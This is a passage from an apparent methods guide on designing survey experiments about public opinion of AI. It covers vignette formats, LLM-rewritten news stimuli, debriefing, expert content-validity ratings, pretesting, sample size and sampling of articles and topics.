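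"Some effect" needs a definition before anyone can calculate this ratio. Hou and colleagues assumed that possible effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation τ of one eighth of the scale's width, or 0.5 points on a five-point scale. If the measured effect is exactly zero and its standard error is s, the Bayes factor is roughly

BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/s²)

With s = 0.06, this gives 8.4 for τ = 0.5 but only 4.3 for τ = 0.25, so the same data are about half as convincing to someone who expected effects half as large. Hou and colleagues repeated their analysis for each technology with τ halved and describe the results as generally consistent. But by their threshold, the number of outcomes with evidence for no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect of humanlike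 wording and weaker evidence against a small one.

The warnings changed some answers. Ratings of AI's impact on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 (Bayes factor in favour of a change: 147,324), and confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85 (Bayes factor: 37). For three other outcomes the evidence favoured no change, and for the remaining eight it was inconclusive.

These figures compare the same 97 people before and after reading, without a randomised comparison, so they share the weakness of Kox and Beretta's design. Some questions also differed between the two surveys. Before reading, for example, people judged whether testing can keep an AI system from being hacked, and afterwards whether it can prevent false statements. But the other four groups took the same two surveys, and their average confidence in testing rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points, so the change in questions is unlikely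 to explain the fall among readers of the warnings.

The before-and-after comparison is misleading for loss of control. Agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell in all five groups, probably because the later statements were more extreme (one was that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off). It fell by only 0.14 points after the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 after the other texts. The warnings may well have made readers more worried than they would otherwise have been, although the official result for this outcome is "inconclusive".

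Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation in their own words, and a language model counted the humanlike phrases. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that these phrases became more common after the warnings, but the Bayes factor of 2.7 is inconclusive on their own scale. They suggest that a text's topic matters more than its style. That is plausible, but the warnings differed from the other articles in source and slant as well as topic.

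Published articles also go out of date. Some participants in 2026 read an announcement of OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, and an explainer that listed Google's chatbot under its old name, Bard.

### Short vignettes and mock articles

A mock article takes longer to write than a three-line vignette, and it is not clear that the extra work improves the experiment. Kreps and Roblin (2019) compared the two in *Treatment format and external validity in international relations experiments*. In January 2018 they asked 1,400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. The country was either a democracy or an autocracy. Some people read a short vignette, and others read a mock online news story with a headline, highlighted quotations and details of the country's region, trade and alliances. A third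 group read the same details as plain text, so that the effect of looking like news could be separated from the effect of length.

People remembered the type of government equally well in every format and found the mock story no more believable, accurate or authentic than the vignettes, but the short vignette produced larger effects. In *Survey Format and the Trade-Off Between Internal and External Validity*, their own summary of the experiment, Kreps and Roblin attribute this to what readers imagined, as in the similar nuclear vignette of Dafoe and colleagues. People who read the short text about an autocracy were the least likely to picture a mostly white and Christian country.

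Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, also found smaller effects in longer texts but explain them differently. They repeated three well-known survey experiments with more than 4,000 people each. In one about a trade deal, adding details that could affect people's opinion of the deal weakened the original effect, while adding irrelevant background had no significant influence. In another about nuclear weapons, the full-length story produced a smaller effect than a shortened version. Extra detail also made people less likely to remember the key fact, though Kreps and Roblin had not found this in their smaller sample.

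If readers' guesses inflate the effect of a short vignette, the longer text gives the better estimate. If the longer text only makes the key fact less noticeable, both estimates are right but measure different things. Brutger and colleagues recommend a sparse text for showing that an effect exists and a detailed one for learning how much it matters among everything else that people read.

| Format | Gains | Losses |
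|---|---|---|
| Short vignette | Readers notice the key fact, and the writer can easily change one thing at a time | Readers imagine the background, and the key fact stands out more than it would in the news |
| Mock news article | The writer controls the background, and the key fact competes with other details as in real news | Effects are weaker and take more respondents to detect, and accidental differences slip in more easily |
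| Edited published article | A journalist has already chosen believable facts and language | The news ages, and heavy editing can attribute false statements to real people |

Brutger and colleagues also varied the countries and politicians in the stories. The weapon's effectiveness affected support for a nuclear strike in much the same way whether the target was Syria, Bolivia, an invented country called Malaguay or an unnamed country. In the third experiment, on immigration, an endorsement by Donald Trump or Joe Biden had more influence than one by an invented politician, but endorsements by little-known senators did not. By analogy, an invented AI company could replace an obscure real one, but perhaps not OpenAI.

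Readers may think of a particular company even when the text doesn't name one. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* reports that about 20% of respondents in Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine had a specific country in mind even though the researchers had encouraged them to think in general terms. An unnamed "AI company" could similarly make readers think of the maker of ChatGPT.

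### Having a language model write the versions

A language model can quickly turn one article into four, but it may change more than the researcher asked for. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) document this unusually well in *When AI Rewrites the News*, though with political news rather than news about AI. They had GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrite articles in a neutral or highly emotional tone, and with balanced or one-sided arguments. Gemini and Claude checked the results, because models tend to prefer their own writing when judging. Three reviewers with expertise in political science then compared the rewritten texts with the originals.

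The neutral versions tended to contain fewer direct quotations, although the prompts did not mention quotations. Quotations from named people can make readers more emotional, so a difference in how readers respond to the two tones could come partly from the quotations. One rewrite of an article about an attack left out that the attacker was Egyptian. The travel ban discussed in the article did not cover Egypt, so the omission hid a weakness in the case for the ban. The models made another article one-sided largely by deleting material, which also shortened it.

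For the experiment, Khatiwada and colleagues chose the article with the best reviews, about the US disaster agency FEMA. To measure balance, they classified each part of the text as for, against or neutral and calculated the entropy of the proportions p:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is 0 if every part takes the same position and 1.58 if the three positions are equally common. As intended, the balanced versions scored higher (1.40 and 1.37) than the one-sided versions (1.30 and 1.22), but the gap is small. The readers, 45 for each version, saw no clear difference either. They rated how far the arguments favoured one side on a seven-point scale, and the balanced pair and the one-sided pair both averaged 5.40. The versions may have been too similar, or the readers may have paid little attention.

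Writers can limit such accidents by giving the model a list of facts, fixing the quotations and length in advance, and comparing the drafts line by line. Model-written prose can be realistic, because newspapers now publish it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a rate of detected AI use above 15% at the newspaper groups Boone and CherryRoad, but under 1% at Hearst and Nash Holdings. A model-written vignette therefore imitates some newspapers better than others.

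### Deception, real names and debriefing

Researchers who present an invented article as real news deceive their respondents. A common defence is that people would not take the story seriously if they knew it was invented. Brutger and colleagues tested this by telling some respondents that the scenario was hypothetical, which made no detectable difference in any of their three experiments. Much deception is therefore probably unnecessary. But their scenarios concerned war, trade and immigration, and the label might matter more when the survey asks whether readers trust the article itself. A researcher can test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the respondents that the story is invented.

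A false report that a named company's AI leaked medical records could harm the company, particularly if a respondent repeats it or closes the survey before learning the truth. Hou and colleagues gave the people in their edited articles fake names to avoid misdescribing real individuals, but kept the real names of companies such as Amazon and Netflix. Another option is to build both versions from true reports, which limits the writer to events that have happened.

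Researchers who deceive participants owe them a *debriefing*, an explanation at the end of what was false and why. It should come after the last question used in the analysis, because the disclosure can change people's answers. Khatiwada and colleagues concealed the role of AI until readers had rated the article, then revealed it, showed them the original and asked for new ratings. Trust fell by about 0.26 points on a seven-point scale (although the paper's abstract reports a modest rise). In *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, late disclosure of hidden AI use lowered the credibility of both the article and its source. If the vignette carried a real newspaper's name, participants may trust that newspaper less because of an article it never published.

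Even an openly hypothetical survey can leave people misinformed. *Breaking Bad?* shows that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations in war. Similarly, asking people whether AI companies should have to report accidents may suggest to them that no law requires it. A good debriefing would tell them what the law says and which parts of the story the researchers made up.

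## Expert review and pretesting

People who have spent weeks on a vignette tend to overlook its mistakes. Before the main survey, researchers can ask experts to check their drafts for errors and show the drafts to a few ordinary readers to see how they understand the text.

### What to ask, and whom

For example, reviewers of the two invented articles about a city that uses AI to check housing benefit claims have at least five things to judge, and hardly anyone is qualified to judge all five.

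| Question | Who can answer it | A fault they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Is the technology right? | AI researchers | The article calls a fixed list of rules "self-learning" |
| Could this happen? | AI researchers and people who know the setting, such as benefits officers | The city pays all 320 wrongly rejected claimants within a day |
| Does it read like news? | Journalists | The official's quotation sounds like an advertisement |
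| Are the versions equally strong? | Survey methodologists in part, but mainly readers | One version has a dull statistic where the other has an evicted family |
| Do the versions differ in anything else? | Survey methodologists | Only the critical version mentions the mayor |

How realistic experts find a scenario can depend on which AI researchers take part. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), researchers rated scenarios of AI risk. On average, they rated the current scenarios as more imminent than the future ones (2.86 against 1.60), as intended. But specialists in AI governance rated the scenarios as more imminent than technical researchers did. A panel from only one of these fields might approve a story that researchers in the other would find far-fetched.

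### Turning judgments into numbers

The usual rating form comes from health research, where experts rate each question in a draft questionnaire from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). For a vignette, the item could be a statement such as "This event could happen", with a separate rating for each version. The *item content validity index* (I-CVI) is the share of experts who give a 3 or a 4. If A of N experts do so, then

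I-CVI = A / N

Five approvals out of six give 5/6 = 0.83. A common rule for panels of six or more requires at least 0.78, so the vignette passes.

Some of those approvals could be luck. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) proposes a correction, a version of the agreement statistic kappa. Suppose that every expert decides by tossing a coin. The probability that exactly five of six approve is then

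p = 6 × 0.5⁶ = 0.094

and the corrected index is

κ = (I-CVI − p) / (1 − p) = (0.833 − 0.094) / (1 − 0.094) = 0.82

Researchers often call values above 0.74 excellent.

The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a different measure in 1975. His experts call each item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If n of N experts choose "essential", the *content validity ratio* is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

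Lawshe's ratio runs from −1 (nobody) through 0 (half the panel) to 1 (everybody). For five out of six it is (5 − 3) / 3 = 0.67. Lawshe also required more agreement than chance would plausibly produce. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated the exact requirements: all six experts in a panel of six, seven out of eight, nine out of ten, or 15 out of 20. Five out of six is too few because six coin tosses give five or more heads 11% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. The same five votes therefore pass the first two standards but fail the third.

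With so few raters, one person can decide the result. The I-CVI falls to 0.67 and the vignette fails if one of the five approving experts changes her mind, and it rises to 1.00 if the dissenter decides to approve. Even if the six were a random sample of all suitable experts, which they rarely are, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would approve would run from 36% to almost 100%. A text that only 60% of experts would accept has a 23% chance of getting at least five votes out of six.

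A coin is also a poor model of a reviewer, because colleagues doing the researcher a favour may approve most of what they see. If each approves four texts in five regardless of quality, at least five of the six will approve a given text 66% of the time. A larger panel wouldn't make them stricter. One safeguard is to include a deliberately faulty vignette in the batch and see who objects.

Treating 3 and 4 alike also makes a draft look better than it is. In *Design and psychometric properties of the Persian knowledge, attitude, and practice*, a 3 on the form for a questionnaire about microplastics meant that the item needed minor revision, so an item that every expert wanted to revise could still score 1.00. In *Development and Preliminary Validation of the Parental Education in Physiotherapy Scale*, seven clinicians gave 31 of 32 items the maximum index, but the experts' comments were evidently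 more useful, leading to changes in the wording of 21 items. The researchers acknowledge that a small panel and the merging of ratings may have raised the scores.

### A round of review

Reviewers should first work alone, so that the most senior one doesn't determine the group's judgment. *Adaptation, further development and evaluation of the measurement properties*, which concerns a questionnaire on community care, collected individual ratings and written comments from four researchers and three practitioners before discussing the results with them. For a news vignette, each reviewer could first judge whether one version is believable on its own, then compare the versions side by side.

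The researchers then revise the texts and ask for a second rating. A correction to one version can unbalance the pair. For example, if an AI researcher wants the critical article to explain why the system made errors, that article becomes longer and more technical than the other. Reviewers may also be inclined to approve revisions that follow their advice, so at least one new reviewer should read the final texts.

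Experts may want more detail than a survey can include. For *Public Continuum Beliefs for Different Levels of Depression Severity*, clinicians helped write descriptions of mild, moderate and severe depression over several consultations. They wanted the three levels to be clearly distinct, but the descriptions also had to be short and simple enough to follow over the telephone.

A useful report of the review gives the number of experts, their fields, how the researchers found them and whether they knew the hypothesis. It also gives the exact questions the experts were asked, their ratings of each version before and after revision, the changes made to the vignettes, and any objections the researchers overruled.

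Some health researchers ask reviewers to diagnose the case in a vignette as well as approve it. For *The classification of feeding and eating disorders in the ICD-11*, a test of the World Health Organization's new diagnostic guidelines, a working group wrote vignettes based on real patients. A second, independent group of specialists then checked that they agreed on the diagnoses. In *Schizophrenia treatment preferences of psychiatrists versus guidelines*, one expert drafted ten cases and three others read, diagnosed and revised them. All seven psychotherapists who checked the vignettes for *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* named the correct disorders.

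Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, come closest to this standard in research on AI. They wrote 24 scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso, each meant to illustrate one of 12 ways generative AI fails, such as making up facts. Eight experts on responsible AI then judged which failure each scenario showed. To match the experts' consensus, Li and colleagues moved two scenarios to a different category and noted other plausible failures in four more.

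A text is less likely to pass this kind of check by luck than to pass a yes-or-no question. If four reviewers answer yes or no by tossing coins, at least three will say yes 31% of the time. If they choose at random among 12 categories, at least three will pick the intended one only 0.2% of the time. An experimenter with two AI frames could similarly remove the labels from the drafts and ask journalists what each draft emphasises.

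*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a looser procedure. Its vignettes described office workers who did a task with or without AI, and 248 people rated how likely they would then be to ask a colleague for help. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed six experts for an hour each. The experts stressed emotional support at work, so the researchers added tasks in which the worker wants reassurance. This substantially improved the vignettes, but there are no expert ratings to show how far the six agreed about the final texts.

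### Why experts cannot stand in for readers

Li and colleagues then surveyed 960 people in the United States about their scenarios. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed those that originate in a company's decisions, such as improper data collection. The expert reviewers could establish that a scenario illustrated such a failure, but not that an ordinary reader would notice it.

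Experts also start from different opinions than the public. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. A peer-reviewed version appeared as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). Each person rated a random 15 of 71 very short scenarios, for example that AI "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

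| Average rating of the scenarios | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Positive overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Experts and the public ranked the 71 scenarios in a similar order. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for how positive each scenario was. So experts can probably tell which of two events the public will like less, but they are less able to judge how strongly the public will react or whether a favourable passage offsets a critical one.

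Brauner and colleagues also estimated how perceived risk and benefit relate to a person's overall opinion. Among experts, each additional point of benefit went with an opinion 0.623 points higher, and each additional point of risk with one 0.195 points lower. For the public the figures were 0.703 and 0.361. Suppose an article raises perceived benefit by 10 points and perceived risk by 32, and that these relationships also hold for the effect of reading it. The change in opinion is then

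- experts: 0.623 × 10 − 0.195 × 32 ≈ 0
- public: 0.703 × 10 − 0.361 × 32 ≈ −4.5

An article that did not change experts' views at all would make the public's views slightly more negative. This calculation is only an illustration, because the estimates compare different people instead of measuring the same people before and after they read an article.

The experts and the public differed in more than expertise. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through personal contacts and published email addresses. The experts had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 78% of them were men. They also answered in English, while the public answered in German. Each scenario had only about 25 expert ratings, so gaps on single scenarios are uncertain. Still, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues also found a large gap in American surveys from 2024, in which 76% of AI experts expected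 AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of US adults.

### Trying the text on readers

In a *cognitive interview*, a researcher asks someone from the intended audience to read the vignette, think aloud, and retell it in their own words. The researcher then asks about particular passages. A reader of the housing-benefit article might say that "the city got 320 claims wrong" without mentioning AI, because she assumes a clerk made the final decision. Experts are likely to miss this problem because they already know what the article is about.

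A few interviews will reveal common misunderstandings but not rare ones. If a share q of readers misunderstands a passage, the chance that at least one of n interviews brings it to light is at best

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With ten interviews, the chance that at least one participant makes a given mistake is 89% if one reader in five makes it, but only 40% if one in twenty does. Fifty interviews would raise the 40% to 92%.

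The interviewees should resemble the people who will take the survey. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), six specialists in AI research, policy and industry thought aloud while completing the questionnaire, and the researchers changed the severity thresholds for harms. Specialists were suitable because the main survey was of experts, but they would be the wrong interviewees for a vignette aimed at the general public.

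*Pilot ratings* show how the versions compare. Readers who don't take part in the main survey rate each version for clarity, credibility, slant and strength. Such a pilot might have shown Khatiwada and colleagues that readers would find their balanced articles as one-sided as the others.

Pretesting can also expose unintended differences between articles. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, people rated the articles about workplace robots on eight scales as part of the main survey. The favourable and hostile articles differed, as they should, on how positive and reassuring they seemed. But they also differed on how professional, convincing, understandable and neutral they seemed, with the favourable articles generally scoring better. Their effect on opinions of robots may therefore partly reflect better writing. Alternatively,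 the writing may have been equally good and readers less willing to believe bad news about robots, in which case editing would not close the gap. A pilot would at least have let the researchers rewrite the hostile articles and see whether the gap closed.

A small pilot cannot prove that two versions are equally credible. With 50 readers per version and a standard deviation of 1.5 on a seven-point scale, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.6 points to either side of the measured difference. Narrowing that to 0.2 points takes about 430 readers per version. A small pilot also won't reveal every weak question. Chow and colleagues tested their survey on 24 people in three waves, but only when they had the full data did they find that a question about expressing frustration to a colleague fitted poorly with the others on its scale, and they dropped it.

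The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is one of the most extensive programmes of testing for messages about AI, in this case about bias in AI systems. FrameWorks is a US organisation that advises advocates on how to talk about social issues. Its staff first showed candidate messages to an advisory group of experts and project partners. They then tried out metaphors in 50 short individual interviews, such as comparing AI to a rigged game or to an amplifier that turns up society's biases. They tested other messages in another 50 interviews in 2024.

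In a pilot survey, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions of it, and answered the same questions again. FrameWorks concluded that reading a definition was enough to improve people's understanding. But everyone read a definition, so there was no control group to measure the effect of simply answering twice. One question also asked whether AI "is designed to search for patterns in data", which people had just read in the definitions. The comparison between definitions is more informative. Two of them, including one that described AI as having no awareness or consciousness, did best and made people less likely to describe AI as sentient.

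FrameWorks also held six two-hour discussions, each with six people, to see whether participants used the messages when talking to one another. Researchers can see in such discussions whether people repeat a metaphor or turn it into a different argument. But one persuasive speaker can sway the other five, so the results are evidence from six conversations rather than 36 independent opinions. The largest tests were three survey experiments with a total of 7,867 adults. FrameWorks says the discussions helped refine the messages for these surveys, but it also reports that the surveys ended in March 2023 and the discussions took place that August, so it is unclear which tests shaped which texts.

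The FrameWorks Institute aims to "effectively shift the discourse around AI technologies", so it looks for the wording that does this best. An experimenter comparing two frames can use the same steps but needs a different criterion. If the experimenter uses a pilot to choose the most persuasive version of one frame but an average version of the other, the frames will differ in strength.

One of the discussion texts also contains an error that an AI researcher should have caught. It describes a system that uses patients' past health spending to predict their risk and decide who needs extra care. According to the text, Black patients, who have historically spent less, are rated as high-risk and lose the extra care. A system that treats spending as a sign of need would instead rate them as low-risk. FrameWorks describes expert feedback only at the start of the project, before its staff refined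 the messages. Experts should review the wording again after the final changes.

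## Random assignment, sample size and number of articles

Once the texts are finished, the researcher must decide who reads which version, how many people to recruit and how many articles to use. Researchers usually think much more about the number of people than the number of articles, but too few articles can make a result as uncertain as too few people can.

### Assigning people to versions

In *simple* assignment, the survey software assigns each respondent by a virtual coin toss, so the groups will differ a little by chance. If 20 of 100 respondents are programmers, 14 or more will end up in the same group about 12% of the time. In *blocked* assignment, the researcher first sorts people by a trait and then randomly assigns half of each block to each version, so that ten programmers read each one. Because online respondents arrive one at a time, the software keeps a shuffled list of versions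 for each block and gives each new respondent the next version on their block's list.

Blocking on a trait improves precision only if the trait predicts the answers. If earlier opinion of AI explains a share R² of the variance in answers, blocking on it multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by about 1 − R². With R² = 0.25, 750 people give the same precision as 1,000 without blocking. In a large sample, researchers can get nearly the same gain with simple random assignment by adjusting for earlier opinion in the analysis. Either way, they have to ask about that opinion before people read the vignette.

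*Factorial* assignment varies two or more features independently. For example, combining two slants with two sources makes four versions. The researcher estimates the effect of slant by comparing everyone who read a favourable text with everyone who read a hostile one, then regroups the same people by source to estimate its effect. Two separate experiments would need twice as many people in total for the same precision.

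### Message and messenger

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomised both the content and the source of a short message about AI's environmental impact. They recruited 2,142 US respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The favourable message said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The unfavourable message said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each message cited either a scientist's work or a news article, and a control group read no message.

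Everyone then rated AI's impact on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5, and the other groups differed from it as follows:

| | Source: scientist | Source: news article |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Hostile text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Three quantities summarise the four numbers:

- content (favourable minus hostile) = ½ [(20.4 + 28.4) + (20.7 + 30.4)] ≈ 50
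- source (scientist minus news) = ½ [(20.4 − 20.7) + (−28.4 + 30.4)] ≈ 0.9
- interaction = (20.4 + 28.4) − (20.7 + 30.4) = −2.3

An *interaction* is a difference between effects. Here, it is how much more the content mattered when the source was a scientist. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 2.5 points for the content and source effects, and about 5 points for the interaction. Content therefore had a very large effect on this belief, while the source had little or none.

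The favourable text also raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, and the hostile text lowered it by 6.3. The hostile text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points and lowered expectations of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5. People who read either text felt slightly less informed about AI and the environment than the control group. The favourable text made AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines more appealing, but the hostile text had no detectable effect on their appeal.

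The source had a detectable effect on only one of 14 outcomes, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge. With 14 outcomes and two texts, chance alone would produce one or two such results at the 5% level. But this was a weak test of whether the source matters, because the two source versions differed by only a few words and neither named a scientist or a newspaper.

The favourable and hostile texts differed in almost every respect. The favourable one was about buildings and the hostile one about systems such as ChatGPT, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may be why the favourable text had more influence on views about heating subsidies. A factorial design separates the effect of content from the effect of source, but it can't show which difference between the texts produced the content effect.

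### What balance tables can show

Many papers include a *balance table*, which compares the groups' age, sex, earlier opinions and other traits. Brodeur and colleagues compared each of their four treatment groups with the control group on 16 traits. In the group that read the favourable text citing a scientist, the share of white respondents was 7.7 percentage points higher than in the control group (p = 0.012). This was one of 64 comparisons. Four of them had p-values below 0.10, fewer than the six or so expected by chance.

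Mutz, Pemantle and Pham (2017), in *The perils of balance testing in experimental design*, argue against balance tests when the random assignment is known to have worked. Any difference in traits between the groups is then due to chance by definition, and the confidence interval already allows for chance. They are most concerned that researchers often then adjust the results for whichever traits turned out uneven. With ten traits there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of adjustments, and choosing one after seeing the balance table makes the stated error rates wrong. It is better to decide beforehand to adjust for traits that predict the answers, whether or not they turn out balanced.

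A balance table can help detect problems such as a programming error or an article so upsetting that its readers quit the survey more often. Kerwin, Rostom and Sterck (2024), in *Striking the Right Balance*, defend testing for this reason but show that the usual overall test gives too many false alarms. With 500 people and 50 traits, it signals imbalance about half the time when it should do so 10% of the time. They recommend repeating the random assignment many times by computer with the same people and counting how often the groups differ as much as the real ones do.

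A balance table can show whether the groups lost participants unevenly only if it covers the people in the final analysis. Brodeur and colleagues' balance tables cover 2,171 people, slightly more than they analysed.

### How many people

The required sample depends on the smallest effect the researcher wants to be able to detect. *Power* is the probability that an experiment will find a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of d is about √(2/n). Setting d = 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

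n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d² per group

An effect of d = 0.2 therefore takes 392 people per group, and d = 0.1 takes 1,568. Halving the effect quadruples the sample.

Brodeur and colleagues planned for an effect size of d = 0.2. Their software gave 394 people per group, because it used a slightly more exact formula. They expected to exclude up to 15% of respondents, so they aimed for 394 / 0.85 ≈ 464 in each of five groups, or 2,320 in total. They collected 2,300 responses and had at least 426 people in each group.

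The formula also explains the ambiguous result of Bingaman and colleagues' 2020 experiment. Each group that read one of their sentences about AI differed from the group that read the control text by about d = 0.09. Detecting a difference that small reliably takes about 1,900 people per group, and the experiment had about 480 per group.

Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true effect is 0.1 and each group has 392 people, power is only 29%. An estimate has to reach 0.14 to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction is at least 40% too large.

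### Why interactions need far more

Suppose a frame has an effect of 0.25 when the source is a scientist and 0.15 when it is a journalist. Detecting the average effect of 0.2 takes 784 people in all, while detecting the difference of 0.1 takes 12,544, or 16 times as many. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why. In a balanced design, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect (5 points against 2.5 in the experiment on AI and the environment), and it is reasonable to expect the interaction to be half as large. It is then a quarter as large relative to its standard error, so detecting it equally reliably takes 4² times the sample.

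Larger interactions take fewer participants to detect, but still many. In an example from the research methods blog Data Colada, the original two-group study has 100 people. A four-group follow-up testing whether a second factor changes the effect needs 400 people if that factor eliminates the effect and 800 if it reduces the effect by 70%.

Researchers sometimes infer that two conditions differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other, without testing the difference itself. In the environmental experiment, the hostile text raised support for regulation by a significant 7.6 points when it cited a scientist and by a non-significant 3.3 points when it cited a news article. The difference of 4.3 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, so these results don't establish that citing a scientist is more persuasive.

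Sommet, Weissman and colleagues (2022), in *How many participants do I need to test an interaction*, simulated several ways of raising power without recruiting more people. Committing in advance to a *one-sided* test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, raised power by 21%. A mixed design, in which each person experiences more than one condition, raised it by 75%.

### One vignette per person or several

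Showing people several vignettes makes the estimated effect more precise because each person can be compared with herself. Suppose N people read both versions, their answers have standard deviation σ, and the correlation between a person's two answers is ρ. The variance of the estimated effect is then 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N. If half of the N people read one version and half read the other, the variance is 4σ²/N. With ρ = 0.5, 250 people who read both versions therefore give as precise an estimate as 1,000 people who each read one.

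The disadvantage is that the first vignette may influence the answer to the second, which is a *carry-over effect*. Take the invented stories about a cancer drug and leaked records, after which support for regulation averaged 4.6 and 5.0. Suppose that people who have already read about the leak still have it in mind and answer 4.9 after the drug story, while people who read about the drug first answer 4.9 after the leak. With the order randomised, the averages are

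- drug story: (4.6 + 4.9) / 2 = 4.75
- leak story: (5.0 + 4.9) / 2 = 4.95

The estimated effect is 0.2, half the true one. Randomising the order spreads the carry-over across both stories but does not remove it. It also lets the researcher analyse only the first story each person read, where the difference is still 0.4. People who see both versions can also guess more easily what the experiment is about.

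Long series of vignettes tire people. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* discusses *planned missingness*, which limits this burden by giving each person only some of the items. A researcher with 40 articles could show each person their own random selection of four.

### When the result belongs to one article

Most framing experiments use a single article for each frame, so a quirk of that article, such as an unusually memorable anecdote, may explain the result. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, point out that this casts doubt on what caused the effect as well as on whether it generalises.

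The uncertainty can be calculated. Let each frame have n readers, divided equally among m articles. Let σ be the standard deviation of answers among people who read the same article, and τ the standard deviation of the average response from one article to another within a frame. The difference between the two frames then has the variance

2σ²/n + 2τ²/m

More people reduce the first term, and only more articles reduce the second. With σ = 1, τ = 0.1 and 1,000 people per frame:

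| Articles per frame | 2σ²/n | 2τ²/m | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0200 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.0040 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.0020 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

Researchers who use one article per frame usually report only the first term, variation among respondents, which gives a standard error of 0.045 and, for a measured effect of 0.2, a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.29. This interval is correct for the two articles in the experiment, but the interval for the two frames in general runs from −0.09 to 0.49. Even a million respondents would narrow it only to about −0.08 to 0.48. Using ten articles per frame, with 100 readers per article, gives an interval from 0.08 to 0.32 with the same number of respondents as the original experiment.

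The value of τ, which measures how much the effect varies among articles with the same frame, is an assumption here, and an experiment with one article per frame cannot estimate it. If all articles with the same frame had the same effect, τ would be zero and one article per frame would be enough.

### Sampling articles and topics

Using more articles helps only if the analysis takes account of them. A *random-effects* model treats the articles as a sample from a larger set:

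answer = α + β × frame + u + e

Here β is the average difference between the frames, u is an article's difference from its frame's average (with standard deviation τ), and e is everything particular to the respondent. A researcher who uses ten articles per frame but omits u will still report 0.045 instead of 0.06. With only a few articles, the estimate of τ is imprecise.

Fong and Grimmer wrote 100 versions of one message for an experiment about the protests in Hong Kong. Each version described a commitment the United States had made to Hong Kong in a 1992 law, but the versions differed in how they named, dated and described the law. On a scale from 0 to 100, the message raised support for helping the protesters by 5.2 points among 1,983 people in 2019 and by 2.7 points among 2,072 people in 2020. Many versions mentioned dates around 1990, which might themselves have affected support. Because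 the texts varied, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for dates afterwards, which reduced the effects only to 4.7 and 2.5 points. All 100 versions described the same law, so the experiment shows how much the result depends on wording but not how it would differ for another subject.

*Topic sampling*, which Scott Clifford, Thomas Leeper and Carlisle Rainey proposed, addresses differences between subjects. Clifford and Rainey, in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, describe it as running many of the possible experiments in parallel. The researcher lists the topics that could serve to test a hypothesis, draws a random sample of them and writes both versions for each. In their main example, some respondents learn which party supports a policy, and the topics are policies such as legalising marijuana. The model gives every topic j its own effect δⱼ:

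answer = αⱼ + δⱼ × treatment + e

and estimates the average of these effects and their standard deviation across topics. Rainey and Clifford (2024), in *Topic Sampling @ SPSA 2024*, recommend 25 to 50 topics and 20% to 50% more respondents than a study of one topic would need. Their illustrative result is an effect of 0.36, give or take 0.25. If the effects follow a bell curve, a study of one randomly chosen topic would then have about a 7% chance of picking one where the true effect is negative.

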